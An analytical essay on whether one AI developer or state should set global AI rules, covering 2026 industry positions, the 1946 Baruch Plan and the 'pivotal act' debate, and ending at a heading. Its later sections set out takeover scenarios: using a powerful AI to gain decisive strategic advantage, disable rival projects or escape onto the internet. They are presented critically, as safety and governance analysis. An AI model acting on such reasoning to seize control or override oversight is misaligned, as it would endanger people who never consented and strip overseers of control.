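# Unilateral leadership in global AI rules: should one developer or state act for humanity?

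## What it means for one actor to set AI rules for everyone

Unilateral rule-setting in artificial intelligence means that one developer, state or bloc sets rules that bind or constrain others without their prior agreement. Its defenders mostly argue that the actor serves the common good and that waiting for agreement would turn out worse, a view that can be called benevolent unilateralism. The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it alone had atomic weapons and had to decide on what terms, if any, to give them up. AI raises the problem again because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and people everywhere live with the results.

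In late 2026, leaders of major AI companies called for rules while the US government rejected global ones. On 30 November the heads of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI published essays calling for limits on their own industry, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants written into law. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that Amodei had made a similar appeal eleven weeks before and that no new law had followed. President Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). While that position holds, each developer's own policy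 largely serves as the rule for its models, including for users in countries that had no say in it.

### Three routes

An actor that wants others to follow its rules can compel them, put conditions on something they need, or restrain itself and hope they do the same. The easiest way to tell these approaches apart is by what happens to those who refuse.

One actor can set AI rules for everyone by compulsion, conditional access or example. An actor using compulsion takes away a rival's ability to refuse, either by disabling its AI project through sabotage or force, or by getting so far ahead that the project stops mattering. An actor using conditional access lets those who refuse keep their projects but denies them advanced chips, customers in a large market, or use of the best models. An actor that only sets an example does little to those who refuse, which makes this route attractive but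 also obviously weak.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that leading by example is more effective than it sounds. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes create the same pressure. This is a plausible account of how a practice spreads among firms that compete for the same few thousand researchers. It is much less clear why it would work on a developer in another country that hires from a different pool, or for a practice that is expensive to copy.

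In practice, actors combine these routes. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the same two companies that asked for limits on themselves also back three bills to tighten American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They are setting an example at home while supporting conditional access abroad, with a condition so strict that it amounts to denying China access.

### The case for acting alone, and the case against

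The case for acting alone begins with speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's tree-creature Treebeard, who needs a full day to greet another tree. AI models, by contrast, took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Negotiation among states has a poor record even when it is given years. A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has met every year since 2017 with halting progress, and Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that governments tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding terms as their capacity to deploy such weapons rose. Another argument is that someone less careful may build the technology first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that declining to build it either deprives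 humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. If these claims hold, an actor who waits for consent leaves the decision to whoever does not wait. But the argument depends heavily on what the rival would have done if left alone. Nobody can observe that, and the actor making the argument is usually the one estimating it.

One objection to acting unilaterally is that an actor with good intentions can be wrong about what its rule or intervention will do. Where many such actors could each take a harmful step alone, one misjudgment is enough to cause harm (the "unilateralist's curse"). Self-interest makes the misjudgment harder to catch. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture", since large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that start-ups cannot, and ABC News' *Anthropic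 and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies have to gain. A bid to lead can also provoke the race it was meant to end. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better safety practice. The stakes are higher between states. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats stability among competing actors as a precondition for getting the benefits of AI, and an open attempt by one of them to win puts that stability at risk. Finally, the people affected have not agreed. Even an act that turns out well leaves them subject to someone they did not choose and cannot remove, which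 some critics would consider wrong whatever the outcome.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

To compel the whole world, an actor would need what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a position of superiority sufficient for military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term common, pairs it with the concept of a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition of a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain.

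A singleton is a way the world is arranged, so an actor that could create one doesn't necessarily do so. A state could hold a decisive advantage and decline to use it. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also doesn't require conquest. A world government that every country joined by treaty would qualify, provided it had the necessary control. Unilateral rule-setting is therefore only one way of arriving at a singleton, and someone could object to it while favouring a singleton formed by consent.

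How would AI deliver such an advantage? Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the argument from the writings of its proponents, in three steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. Progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers, and whoever crosses this threshold first pulls away.
2. The leader turns its AI to weapons, defences and industry. The proposed examples include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, coordinated drone swarms and an explosion in production capacity.
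3. The leader uses the resulting position, by threat or by force, to stop all other AI programmes, which makes its dominance permanent.

In the first step, "pulling away" could refer to the ratio of capabilities, the absolute gap between them, or the lead in months. Suppose capability doubles every $d$ months and a follower moves along the same curve $L$ months behind. The leader is then $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as the follower. With a four-month doubling time and a four-month lead, the leader stays twice as capable. The absolute gap grows without limit, but the follower remains four months behind. If faster research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lead makes the leader four times as capable, and the ratio keeps climbing if the doubling time keeps shrinking. The shared curve alone doesn't lengthen the lead in months, but the lead can grow if the leader's progress depends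 on something the follower cannot copy, such as a much larger stock of chips.

In this simple model, the leader may be enormously stronger for a time, but the follower eventually reaches the same level. The lead becomes permanent in the third step, when the leader uses its temporary advantage to stop everyone else. This seems to be the central problem for anyone who hopes to lead benignly, because if they don't use that advantage, others may catch up a few months later.

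Many people doubt that winning the AI race would let one actor set the rules. Amadori and colleagues describe two such views. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, so the winner of the race would control nothing. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to automate a large share of human work without giving any one actor the military means to prevail over the rest. On either view, a developer that races for decisive advantage in order to write good rules is making a mistake.

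### Who is ahead, and by how much

The lead here means the time a rival would need to match the leader's present capability. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's November 2026 estimates that American developers are usually at most a few months ahead of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes him as writing in October that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

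These numbers come from one man, who runs one of the companies. A close domestic race makes Anthropic appear to give up a lot when it delays, and a close Chinese pursuit supports the export controls he favours. The numbers may well be right, and he is better placed than almost anyone to know. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined a related question. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI assistance. This estimate is relevant to the first step of the argument for decisive advantage. It means a three-month lead in 2026 probably represents more capability than the same lead did in 2025, but it does not measure how far ahead Anthropic is.

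Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reduce the leader's advantage for some purposes. A group that cannot train a frontier model can wait for someone to release an open-weight model, so the leader's margin over the rest of the world is its distance from the best open-weight model, whoever made it. A developer cannot take back copies that others have already downloaded. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise in ways that remove the safeguards.

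A lead of a few months leaves little time for any of the three routes. To compel others, the leader would have to turn a better model into a working means of disabling every serious rival, find them all, and act before the nearest one reached the same level and could defend itself. The United States may be six to twelve months ahead of China, but any single American company is only a few months ahead of its closest competitors, so a company would find it much harder to act alone.

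A developer that withholds its best model from customers who reject its terms sets them back by only about the length of its lead, because they can buy a competitor's model that is a few months behind. Control over chips or a large market doesn't depend on having the best model, so it can outlast a lead in models. But limits on chips take time to slow a rival down, and a rival already close behind may reach the dangerous level of capability first. Market rules are limited too, because a government can keep a model from its own consumers without stopping a rival abroad from building the next one.

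A developer that slows down to set an example gives up part of its lead. Anthropic's announced delay of at least six weeks in training its next model would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor that didn't pause, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over China. Amodei also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build the next one. A company that did this alone could lose its whole domestic lead in one such wait, which partly explains why he wants a law.

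### States hold the law, developers hold the models

Anyone who proposes that "we" should govern AI has to say who "we" are. Chesterman, a scholar of international law reviewing a book on global AI governance, complains that the word hides the distribution of power. States can regulate markets, restrict strategic inputs and impose costs on firms, but a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. He says the most important chokepoints, from computing power and cloud services to the models themselves, lie with a few firms in a few jurisdictions.

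The gap shows in the texts that states adopt. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, United Nations members committed to bring their legislation on digital technologies into line with international law, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights. Even the states' own rules leave out many countries. According to a United Nations estimate from the same year, only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most prominent AI governance initiatives, and about a hundred countries had joined none.

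Governments do have some power here, as Chesterman acknowledges. American export controls limit who can obtain the chips for a frontier system, and in January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of certain advanced closed models. The next administration kept and adapted the chip controls, but it declined to enforce the rule on weights and moved to rescind it. A rule that one state sets for the world can evidently disappear after that state's next election. By mid-2026 the government had arranged to examine frontier models before release, but companies took part voluntarily and the tests were classified.

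Developers can also impose terms on governments. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense argued publicly after Amodei asked that the military not use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Some readers will see a private firm overruling an elected government on defence, while others will see a supplier acting on its conscience. In either case, the US government could still regulate the firm. A developer that claims to lead for humanity is subject to the laws of one country, and a state that makes the same claim relies on systems it mostly does not build.

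### Five questions for each case

Five questions make it possible to compare a plan from 1946, a proposal for a single developer to stop all others and an EU regulation on AI, even though the three have little in common on the surface.

An actor's power depends on what it can do to those who refuse its rules and how long it can keep doing it. A monopoly that lasts a few months supports different demands from one that lasts a decade.

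An actor that sets AI rules for everyone usually claims to serve everyone's good, but it may also have narrower aims. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* commits the company to build AI "in service of humanity" and rejects the concentration of power in a few companies, governments or individuals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* includes a commercial and a national perspective alongside the human one. Amodei writes about benefits for the world and also about keeping authoritarian states from building AI first. These aims may be compatible, but a plan to keep part of humanity behind is in some tension with a claim to act for all of it.

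One question about a unilateral act is who consented to it. Consent here means agreement by the people affected or their representatives, given before the act and with a real option to refuse. Even an act of Congress that governed every frontier model in the United States would have the consent only of Americans, through their representatives, and not of anyone else who uses those models.

To be competent to set AI rules for everyone, an actor must be likely to tell a beneficial rule from a harmful one and able to carry the rule out. Neither good intentions nor technical skill is enough to establish this competence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warn that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that does what its developers intend, if it is far enough beyond their understanding.

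Others might respond to a unilateral rule by complying, copying it, ignoring it, building their own supply of whatever the actor withheld, or speeding up their own AI development. Compliance alone is weak evidence of legitimacy, which gives others a reason to follow a rule beyond fear or advantage. A firm that obeys to keep its customers may stop when it finds other customers, and a government that obeys to keep its chips may stop when it finds another supplier.

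## The 1946 Baruch Plan and the American atomic monopoly

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its bombs, on conditions, and to place atomic energy everywhere under an international authority. A state with a monopoly on a dangerous technology was proposing rules for the whole world, including itself, but the Soviet Union refused them.

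The monopoly was weaker than most people believed at the time, including those in charge of it. In January 1946, a military planning committee assumed that the Air Corps had 196 atomic bombs. The United States had about seven, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were.

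Officials also disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, wrote in a September 1944 memo that other countries could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, usually said twenty. Groves was trying to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that a trust set up for the purpose controlled 97% of global output. He treated the effort as a state secret, so almost nobody could check the reasoning behind his twenty-year estimate, and Truman accepted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five years after Bush and Conant's memo.

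### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The first detailed American plan came from five consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power authority, chaired them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best-known member. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) assumed that the monopoly could not last. They expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever the United States did, so giving up the monopoly meant losing it somewhat sooner.

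The consultants did not think a ban backed by inspectors would work. If each country kept its own uranium mines and plants, everyone's safety would depend on inspectors catching a government that had the materials at hand and a reason to cheat. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run every activity with a military use, while states kept the research and power reactors that the consultants considered safe. Any government operating a dangerous plant would then be breaking the rules, so nobody would need to work out what it intended. The Authority would also do its own weapons research so that it could recognise threats.

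The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles across many countries in case one country seized the plants on its soil. A seizure would be a clear sign of warlike intent, and other countries could respond by taking over the plants on their own territory. This was a clever way to try to make the plan safe to join, even for a state that expected it to fail.

Part of the plan rested on a technical mistake. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that it could still produce power but could not readily be used in bombs. They admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process. Other scientists soon called the idea impractical, and they were right. Without denaturing, it was much harder to separate safe activities from dangerous ones.

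The transition also favoured the United States. Control would start with raw materials, move on to industrial plants and reach explosives last, and the consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They assured American readers that if the effort collapsed partway, the country would "at all times be in a favorable position" in atomic weapons. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort by as much as a year. The United States would lose little by this, but a Soviet reader could see from the same passages that it would keep its bombs until the end of the transition.

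### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and made three main changes to it, all of which Zaidi and Dafoe consider more hawkish or friendlier to business.

Baruch's best-known change concerned punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punitive action. Baruch wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The United Nations Charter let any of the five great powers veto punishment, but he insisted that no veto should protect a violator. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left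 too little time for extended debate.

Baruch's second change was to the schedule. He wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States would stop making bombs only once a full system of control, including punishments, was working. Starting with raw materials was the consultants' idea, but they had left the schedule open to negotiation, and Baruch largely fixed it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the result a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had, decide it disliked the way things were going, and leave with its arsenal intact. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that Moscow had only two cards to play, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether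 to continue the game.

Baruch's third change returned most mining and refining to private companies, under inspection or licence. This weakened the logic of the original design, which depended on only the Authority handling the dangerous materials.

Baruch claimed to speak for more than his country. He addressed the delegates as fellow citizens of the world and told them they represented "the peoples of the world" as well as their governments. But he also made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so Congress could still reject any agreement the delegates reached.

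Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was not worth fighting over. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even with war, and no vote at the United Nations would stop them. The critics seem right on this point. But Baruch had told the American public that his position on the veto was essential, which left him little room to trade it for something more useful.

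### Gromyko's answer and the December vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. Countries would agree not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing stocks within three months. They would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb.

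*Soviet's Proposal* reports that Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied by listing failed agreements to outlaw weapons and practices of war, going back to the poisoning of wells. Gromyko later denied that he wanted to leave punishment to each nation alone. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a committee in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so it could have blocked any sanction against itself.

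Neither side moved much over the next six months. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report that followed Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home Gromyko's main objections that day: the report did not put the control system under the Security Council, amounted to rewriting the Charter, and did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the text included the no-veto recommendation Baruch had insisted on.

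The vote was ten to none, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, the one country close to building its own bomb, which had declined to support it. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the United Nations record of the debate there, the Soviet Union complained that the American proposals were one-sided and grew out of a wish for a monopoly on atomic energy production. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, though token debate continued into 1948.

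Supporters of the majority plan later tried to answer the complaint about stages. According to the United Nations record, one of them promised in a General Assembly debate that nuclear fuel would be removed from American weapons at the same moment as from anyone else's. An offer like that in June 1946 would at least have made the Soviet objection harder to sustain.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept working on atomic weapons while they negotiated. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and to more than 10,000 atomic and hydrogen bombs by 1959.

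### Britain, the ally

Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme, then paused it under the pressure of war and sent its expertise to the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. In return, the Quebec Agreement of 1943 required the United States to get British consent before using the bomb, a right no other country had. Britain gave that consent in July 1945.

The partnership did not last long after the war. Very few people knew what Roosevelt and Churchill had promised each other. Zaidi and Dafoe write that even Truman had not known of their wartime agreement to cooperate on atomic development, and that he ignored it once he found out. In December 1945, Secretary of State Byrnes negotiated directly with Moscow over atomic control, which offended the British, who wanted to take part. The McMahon Act then ended most cooperation in August 1946. Congress was cutting off a country that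 had helped produce the atomic knowledge Baruch was then offering to share, in stages, with the entire world.

The United States had reason to be careful about sharing atomic information, even with allies. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the British team, had passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

Britain restarted its bomb programme after the bombing of Japan in 1945 and tested its first bomb in October 1952. The McMahon Act cannot fully explain this decision, since it was passed a year after the programme restarted, but it removed the main alternative, a share in the American programme. Britain's right of consent had depended on American goodwill from the beginning, and Britain had no way to enforce that right once the war was over.

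### The case for compulsion

Some people thought the United States should replace its offers with threats. The most surprising of them was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was known for his pacifism. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historian David Blitz, report that he called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan to promote global peace. A man who heard him speak remembered him calling for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. The two positions differ morally, since someone who makes a threat hopes not to carry it out. They are closer in practice, because Moscow would have given way only if it believed the attack would come.

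As the listener recalled it, Russell's argument had four steps:

1. The Soviet Union would soon have atomic bombs.
2. History showed that two such rivals would sooner or later go to war.
3. That war would be infinitely more devastating than either world war.
4. The only way to prevent it was to act while one side still had no bomb.

This may be the purest case for pre-emption anyone has made, and its author had no obvious personal stake in it. He was right about the first step and may well have been right about the third. The second turned out to be false, or at least did not come true before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. One lucky outcome doesn't show that the risk was small, but it does show how heavily the argument relied on a prediction about the distant future that sounded like common sense to an extremely intelligent man.

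Others wanted to impose the plan by force. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Several American generals also favoured preventive force.

The United States would have had difficulty enforcing an atomic ultimatum. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and had problems assembling and delivering them. Its planners did not know where many of the targets were, and its army had largely gone home. A strike would probably have started a general war in which Soviet forces occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate millions of Soviet deaths, hundreds of thousands or more among American allies, and tens of thousands of American combat deaths. Most of the harm would therefore have fallen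 on people who had no part in the decision, including the allies the ultimatum was supposed to protect.

The atomic monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, as the term is used in discussions of AI. The United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but it probably could not have stopped the Soviet bomb programme. Many American officials were also so sure of their lead that they opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests, and this overconfidence weakened the case for attacking.

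### Three explanations of the failure

Historians and participants have blamed the terms, Soviet determination to get the bomb, and American reluctance to give it up. A simple inequality helps to separate the three. Suppose Soviet leaders put the value of a plan carried through to the end at $G$. Let $E$ be the value of opening their territory to inspection and then watching the United States walk away with its bombs, and let $B$ be the value of refusing and building their own. If they thought the United States would carry the plan through with probability $p$, joining made sense only if

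$$pG + (1-p)E > B.$$

With invented values of $G=10$, $B=6$ and $E=0$, the Soviets would have needed to be more than 60% sure that the Americans would follow through. Better terms during the transition, raising $E$ to 3, would have lowered that threshold to about 43%. American reluctance lowers $p$. But if $B$ is at least as large as $G$, and being exposed is worse than either, no terms or amount of trust would be enough.

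There is strong evidence that the terms were bad. The plan's order of stages exposed the Soviet Union first, and the Authority would have answered to a United Nations in which the United States and its allies held a majority. A Soviet physicist advising his delegation expected that any such body would probably be American in practice. American control would have made even a completed plan less valuable.

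American reluctance is also well documented. Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a softer one, because they assumed that without a deal the United States would stay ahead for decades. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda. The State Department's plan for Byrnes's Moscow trip in December 1945 had been looser, allowing one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes left key passages on stages out of what he presented there, which upset Truman, who made him put them back.

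Soviet determination to build a bomb would have been enough on its own to make the plan fail. Stalin was committed to a bomb after August 1945, did not appear to fear an arms race, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil under any plan. The Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show him and his foreign minister, Molotov, following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. His account therefore also supports the explanation that the United States was unwilling to give up its weapons.

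Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, and that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have changed the result. That seems the most likely reading, though they concede that historians have studied the Soviet side much less. Goodwill might not have solved the problem of inspections, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it what to bomb, and a state without a bomb had good reason to fear that. Still, nobody offered Stalin terms that a reasonable rival would have accepted. He would probably have refused them, but by not offering them the United States gave up the chance to find out and to show everyone else his refusal.

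### How far the comparison with AI goes

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case because nuclear technology, like AI, promised large benefits and posed large dangers. The science was moving fast, its effects were very uncertain, and powerful states were racing to develop the technology. They also find the case somewhat encouraging, because the radical proposal of international ownership of atomic energy became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, with support from people who were not idealists. But that support was shallow, and much of it disappeared within months as relations with Moscow worsened and news broke of a Soviet spy ring.

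Zaidi and Dafoe also describe how AI differs from nuclear technology. States owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most AI. Uranium, large plants and test explosions gave inspectors something physical to look for, and controlling the supply chain did little harm to the rest of industry. AI is already used throughout the economy, and the barriers to developing it are lower. The danger of a bomb was obvious after Hiroshima, whereas many people find the accident risks of AI subtle or far-fetched. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more public and international than nuclear science had been. That is less true now that the leading developers keep their best models closed and sometimes delay releasing them for months.

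For a leader, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be what happens when others catch up. Once a country can retaliate after a first strike, more bombs add little to its security, so the Soviet Union could be safe with far fewer bombs than the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. A rival asked to accept limits on AI while it is behind therefore can't count on a modest capability to protect it, which could make it even less willing to sign than Stalin was.

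There is also less time to negotiate now than in 1946. The formal talks that year took about six months of a four-year monopoly. If the American lead over China in AI is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, talks of the same length would use up at least half of it. Proposals to win a decisive lead first and write the rules afterwards would have to fit into the remaining time.

Smaller agreements may be more realistic. The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and in 1957 a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency took up partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. In a blog post on AI, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei concludes that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Targeted enforcement for AI would require something inspectors can count or measure, as they can uranium,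 and advanced chips are the most obvious candidate.

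## One developer stopping all others with its own AI

A company with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to stop every other company's AI project. Some AI safety researchers have argued that the first careful developer able to do this should do it, and they call such a step a pivotal act. It is probably the most extreme form of benevolent unilateralism in the debate about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, did more than anyone to develop the idea. MIRI itself now campaigns for an agreement between governments.

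### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's 2015 definition appears in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. The entry reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". That horizon excludes almost everything. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market wouldn't qualify, because AI would be just as dangerous afterwards. Arbital calls this a "guarded term" because people will be tempted to stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on.

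The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, and only the red ones turn out well. Dealing 1% more slowly doesn't change the game, but raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal.

Delay alone is therefore not enough. The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for anything that holds back artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches humans in all areas) for a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can count if someone has a plan for using that time to achieve lasting safety. A developer that stops its rivals for a year without such a plan will face the same problem when the year is over.

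Not every example on Arbital's list involves stopping anyone. In one, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so a three-month lead would give each copy 2,500 years to work on making AI safe. But the list also includes an AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, and most of the controversy has been about that example.

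### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI, as his usual example of a pivotal act. He doesn't advocate it, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how drastic a real pivotal act would have to be. He says that every real candidate he knows of is too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss. Readers therefore have to judge a proposal without knowing what it is.

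His argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Several projects will become able to build AI that could destroy the world. Yudkowsky expects five more to reach that point within two years of the first.
2. At least one of them will be careless. If the large developers all hold back, smaller ones will get there later, as chips and methods spread.
3. Persuasion and regulation will not stop all of them in time.
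4. An AI too weak to be dangerous cannot stop them either.
5. The first careful developer must therefore use a powerful AI to prevent the rest from building theirs.

The first step assumes that the leader has some time, but not much. Amodei estimates that the gap between American developers is a few months at most, far shorter than two years. A shorter gap makes acting more urgent but also harder to do well.

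The second step is stronger when there are more projects. If five followers each have an independent 90% chance of handling dangerous AI safely, the chance that all five succeed is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. With twenty followers, it falls to 12%. Real developers aren't independent, since a good safety method can spread from one to another, but the chance of at least one failure still rises as more of them join. Having more developers also weakens the case for the proposed remedy, because several could each conclude that they are the careful one and should act (the unilateralist's curse again).

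The third step assumes that governments will stay slow even as the evidence becomes more alarming. Yudkowsky treats this as almost settled. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that if all the powerful actors refrained from building AGI, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both halted across the whole Earth.

The fourth step is about alignment. Yudkowsky argues that no "weak" pivotal acts exist, meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop all the others. Using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter might be nice, he writes, but it wouldn't stop a rival from catching up six months later. An AI that could shut down every competitor would be capable enough to kill everyone if its goals were slightly wrong, and its makers could not rehearse the act. The careful developer therefore first has to solve the problem it expects the others to fail at, and do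 so in a hurry. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that did the job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction, but most people don't think that, and under this plan the developer would act without consulting them.

The last step depends on secrecy. If rivals or a government learn of the plan early, they can defend themselves, speed up their own AI development or take the developer's AI away.

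### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, criticised the idea in 2022. He had heard versions of it from dozens of people, and at least a dozen had seriously told him that a laboratory should shut down its rivals by force. He defined force as sabotage, threats and other violations of property or of the norms of public communication, even if nobody got hurt. He was relieved that the leading laboratories did not seem to support the idea.

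Most of his objections concern the years before any act takes place. A laboratory that plans to disable its competitors has fewer people it can hire, because employees must tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Those employees will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As the company grows, they will also start to distrust each other, because a new colleague who doubts the plan looks like someone who might betray it. The chief executive has reason to be nervous too, since an employee who would break into another company for the greater good might do the same to their own.

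Employees also change jobs, so rivals will probably learn of the plan. They would fear for their equipment, and perhaps for their safety, and would rush to reach advanced AI first. Inside the laboratory, people would feel pressure to use a new capability at once, before anyone could defend against it. A plan meant to end the race safely would therefore make the race more dangerous well before it stopped any rival.

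Commenters on Critch's post added that states would intervene. One expected the nearest government to seize the AI as soon as the developer revealed it. Another predicted that after the chips melted, every government would regard the developer as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories and race harder than before. Preventing that would take a much more capable AI than melting the chips seemed to need, because the AI would have to hold off every army in the world, and the developer might have to start governing.

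The developer may also be unable to act quickly enough. A commenter who had worked on hardware and software systems estimated that less than 1% of the engineering effort had gone into finding a solution, and the rest into building and debugging it. Even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, standard electronic components alone took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, about as long as an entire three-month lead.

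Critch also argues that the danger from other AGI projects doesn't imply that the first developer should use force to stop them. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of those projects will probably build an unsafe version if the world lets them keep running. But he thinks the first developer doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Regulation is difficult, but that doesn't show that a private attack would go better.

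Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware by force in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes onto the internet. But he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves.

### The pivotal process

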